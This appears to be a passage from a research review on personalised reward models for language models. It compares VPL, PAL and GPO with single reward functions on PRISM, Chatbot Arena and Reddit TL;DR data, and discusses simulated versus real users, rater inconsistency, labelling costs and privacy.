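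PRISM and Community Alignment have enough linked labels for mixture models, VPL, PAL and reward features. But if a developer keeps half of each person's labels for testing, only nine or ten are left from a typical PRISM participant, compared with more than 30 from a typical Community Alignment annotator. With simulated raters, Barreto and colleagues' model began to outperform a single reward function somewhere between five and ten pairs, so PRISM is close to the minimum for methods of that kind.

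Both datasets also record which of four responses each person liked best. This suits the theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues use to identify a distribution of reward functions from one choice per person. The theorem assumes that people's tastes don't affect which responses they see, which may not hold when annotators write their own prompts. Pairwise calibration uses vote shares, which are available for the Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people answered and for the Reddit TL;DR pairs with several labels.

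The busiest Reddit TL;DR annotators have labelled enough pairs to train a separate reward model for each of them. But a few dozen annotators are too few to show how common each reward function is in a wider population.

None of the six datasets is well suited to distinguishing firm disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency, because that requires asking the same person the same question twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that people rarely rate the same response twice in widely used preference datasets.

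Even a long record reveals little about a user if the responses don't differ in ways that matter to people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested this by generating new responses to PRISM's opening prompts and having GPT-4o choose between them according to one of four cultural values, such as traditional or secular ones. When the responses were independent samples from one language model, four training and prompting methods failed to move a model towards the chosen value. When a model wrote responses that deliberately contrasted with one another, win rates for the methods that trained the model rose from near 50% to between 70% and 90%. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the models would suit real people, but it shows that the choice of responses can matter a great deal for the same prompts. Community Alignment therefore uses three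 contrasting responses and one ordinary one in each opening turn.

### Personalised reward models on real labels

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues tested VPL, PAL and group preference optimization (GPO) on the users described earlier, whose median number of pairs was 7 in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM. GPO trains a small network to predict a user's new choices from their earlier ones. They also fine-tuned a single Bradley–Terry reward function. The table shows that function's accuracy and how far the personalised models fell below it.

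| | Chatbot Arena, 3B model | Chatbot Arena, 8B model | PRISM, 3B model | PRISM, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward function | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| VPL | −12.3 points | −13.4 | −3.4 | −6.1 |
| PAL | −8.4 | −11.6 | −4.9 | −10.1 |
| GPO | −15.1 | −11.6 | −6.4 | −7.8 |

Every personalised model did worse than the single reward function, but the single reward function had much more training data because it learned from the unfiltered datasets, including people with too few pairs to personalise for. The personalised models had only 23 training users on Chatbot Arena and 280 on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues were also proposing a rival method, which writes a short description of each user from their past choices.

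Their tests of that method offer a fairer comparison, because they added the descriptions to the same kind of fine-tuned reward model. Accuracy changed by between −2.5 and +1.4 points, all within the margin of error, depending on the dataset, the size of the model and whether it was also given examples of the user's choices. The descriptions helped more when a language model was used as the judge without fine-tuning. On Chatbot Arena, a 70-billion-parameter judge gained about 0.8 points for each additional pair from the user, between 2 and 15 pairs. But its best score was 62.0%, compared with 71.5% for a single reward function fine-tuned from the same model.

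These results agree with the PerSPL test, in which a general reward model easily beat VPL on Chatbot Arena users. They don't cover LoRe, which gained 10 points over a single reward function on PRISM in its developers' own experiment.

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, including VPL, GPO and a separate reward model for each user. On the five busiest Reddit TL;DR annotators, seven of the methods did about as well as a single shared reward function. The eighth, which put three of the user's past choices into a language model's prompt, did little better than guessing. The annotators mostly agreed with one another, which left little to personalise. A shortage of data per person doesn't explain the lack of improvement, because these annotators had supplied far more labels than any method for new users would require.

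People don't always want personalised answers either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, giving about nine usable judgements each. In each pair, only one answer drew on stored information about the person. When the chatbot had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with personal information 39% of the time and the one without it 42%. When its instructions encouraged it to personalise whenever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

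The researchers then trained a reward model that accounts for how an answer uses personal information. It predicted 72.8% of choices by people outside the training data, compared with 59.6% for a language model used as a judge and an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. The test used only 291 pairs on which people had strong preferences, so accuracy on ordinary pairs would probably be lower. The model uses the same weights for everyone and needs no labelled pairs from a new user, so it is an alternative to estimating a reward function for each person.

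Predicting what people think of personalised answers seems hard in general. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), small reward models trained on human ratings of such answers reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Stronger language models did about as well without this training.

### Why simulated users are easier

Dong and colleagues ran the same eight methods on two sets of simulated users, P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM. P-SOUPS has users with opposite tastes in expertise, detail and style. PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models in place of people.

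| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 8 simulated | 5 real |
| Pairs on which anyone disagrees | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| How often each user agrees with the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Consistency of each user's answers | Perfect | Perfect | Unknown |

Personalising helped most on P-SOUPS, where a single reward function can hardly do better than chance. The gap between methods reached 36 points when users strongly disagreed. Training on the simulated users' preferences lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%, while training on Reddit TL;DR barely affected them.

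A method also needs fewer labels when user types differ sharply and users are perfectly consistent. If two types disagree on every pair and users never make mistakes, one label identifies a new user's type. If the types disagree on only half of the pairs and users follow their type's preference 80% of the time, it takes about ten labels to collect five on disputed pairs, and the majority of those five still indicates the wrong type 6% of the time.

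Having only a few types helps too, because a developer can learn each one from many examples. On PersonalLLM, GPO needed 30 to 300 pairs from a new user to nearly match separate reward models trained on about 100,000 pairs each. Nobody in the datasets above is known to have labelled close to 100,000 pairs, and real people don't fall into eight known types.

Real people are also inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is one of the few papers to measure this. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but the sample is too small to be sure this difference is real. The researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so agreement might be lower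 on typical pairs. However, they counted a switch to "about the same" as disagreement, which may have lowered the measured rate.

This inconsistency limits the accuracy of any reward model. If a person picks their usual favourite with the same probability p on every pair, two independent answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. A perfect model of that person would predict 80% of their choices. If people are instead certain about 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest, they also agree with themselves 68% of the time, but a perfect model would be right only 68% of the time. Any other mix of firm and weak preferences gives a limit between these two. For simulated users who never contradict themselves, the limit is 100%.

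Dong and colleagues call the gap between this limit and the accuracy of a single reward function the "room for personalization". On Chatbot Arena, the single reward functions in the table above scored 68% and 69%. If the same limits applied there, personalising could add at most about 12 points and perhaps nothing.

### What more labels per person cost

PRISM participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £10.50 each, or 58p per turn. HUMAINE paid the same hourly rate. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90, depending on annotators' country and education. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid $7 for a session of about half an hour, which covered up to 15 pairs.

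Part of this money goes toward collecting information about each person. For example, PRISM participants filled in a survey before their first conversation, and a developer pays for that survey only once per person. Extra pairs from the same person are therefore cheaper than pairs from someone new, which weakens the case for collecting one label per person in the earlier calculation with 10,000 labels.

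Longer sessions may produce worse labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured how many times in a row each of three annotators gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. The trend was clear for two of the three, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in those last batches. They labelled the sentiment of texts, so the size of the effect may be different for preference pairs.

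Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that long or distressing work could push many annotators' choices in the same direction. Unlike random mistakes, such errors wouldn't average out across people. The paper reports no measurements, and testing the hypothesis on existing data would be difficult because public datasets usually lack information about breaks, workload and time on task.

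Preferences can also change while a developer is collecting labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined 44 cases in which PRISM participants scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 57% of these cases involved content people had no real preference about, and that 32% involved preferences formed on the spot. They selected the cases for inconsistency, so these percentages don't show how common inconsistency is.

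Removing inconsistent annotators could remove a real difference in attitudes along with the noise. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 100 people, the less consistent half rated prompts as less harmful by an average of 13 points out of 100. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Age, politics and other personal characteristics hardly predicted who would be inconsistent.

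All of these repeats cover short periods. Ryan and colleagues say that academic researchers have no large dataset of real users' preferences over hundreds of conversations, so nobody can use public data to check how long a fitted reward function stays accurate.

Linking labels creates a privacy risk that anonymous labels largely avoid. PRISM uses pseudonymous IDs, but each ID links a person's age, country of birth and religion to conversations about their values and controversial subjects. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants extracted information from their own ChatGPT accounts so that the researchers never received their full histories. Dong and colleagues name privacy and cost as obstacles to collecting large personal datasets, but they don't measure how easily someone could identify a person from linked labels.

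Most people who aren't paid to stay answer a few questions and leave. Ryan and colleagues required at least five pairs per user and filtered for questions on which tastes might differ, which left only 131 of the 13,383 Chatbot Arena users. They could write user descriptions for 59% of the PRISM training examples but only 18% of those from Chatbot Arena, because the other users had supplied too little data. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a personalised reward model that needs just three past choices from each user, and lists even this as a limitation.
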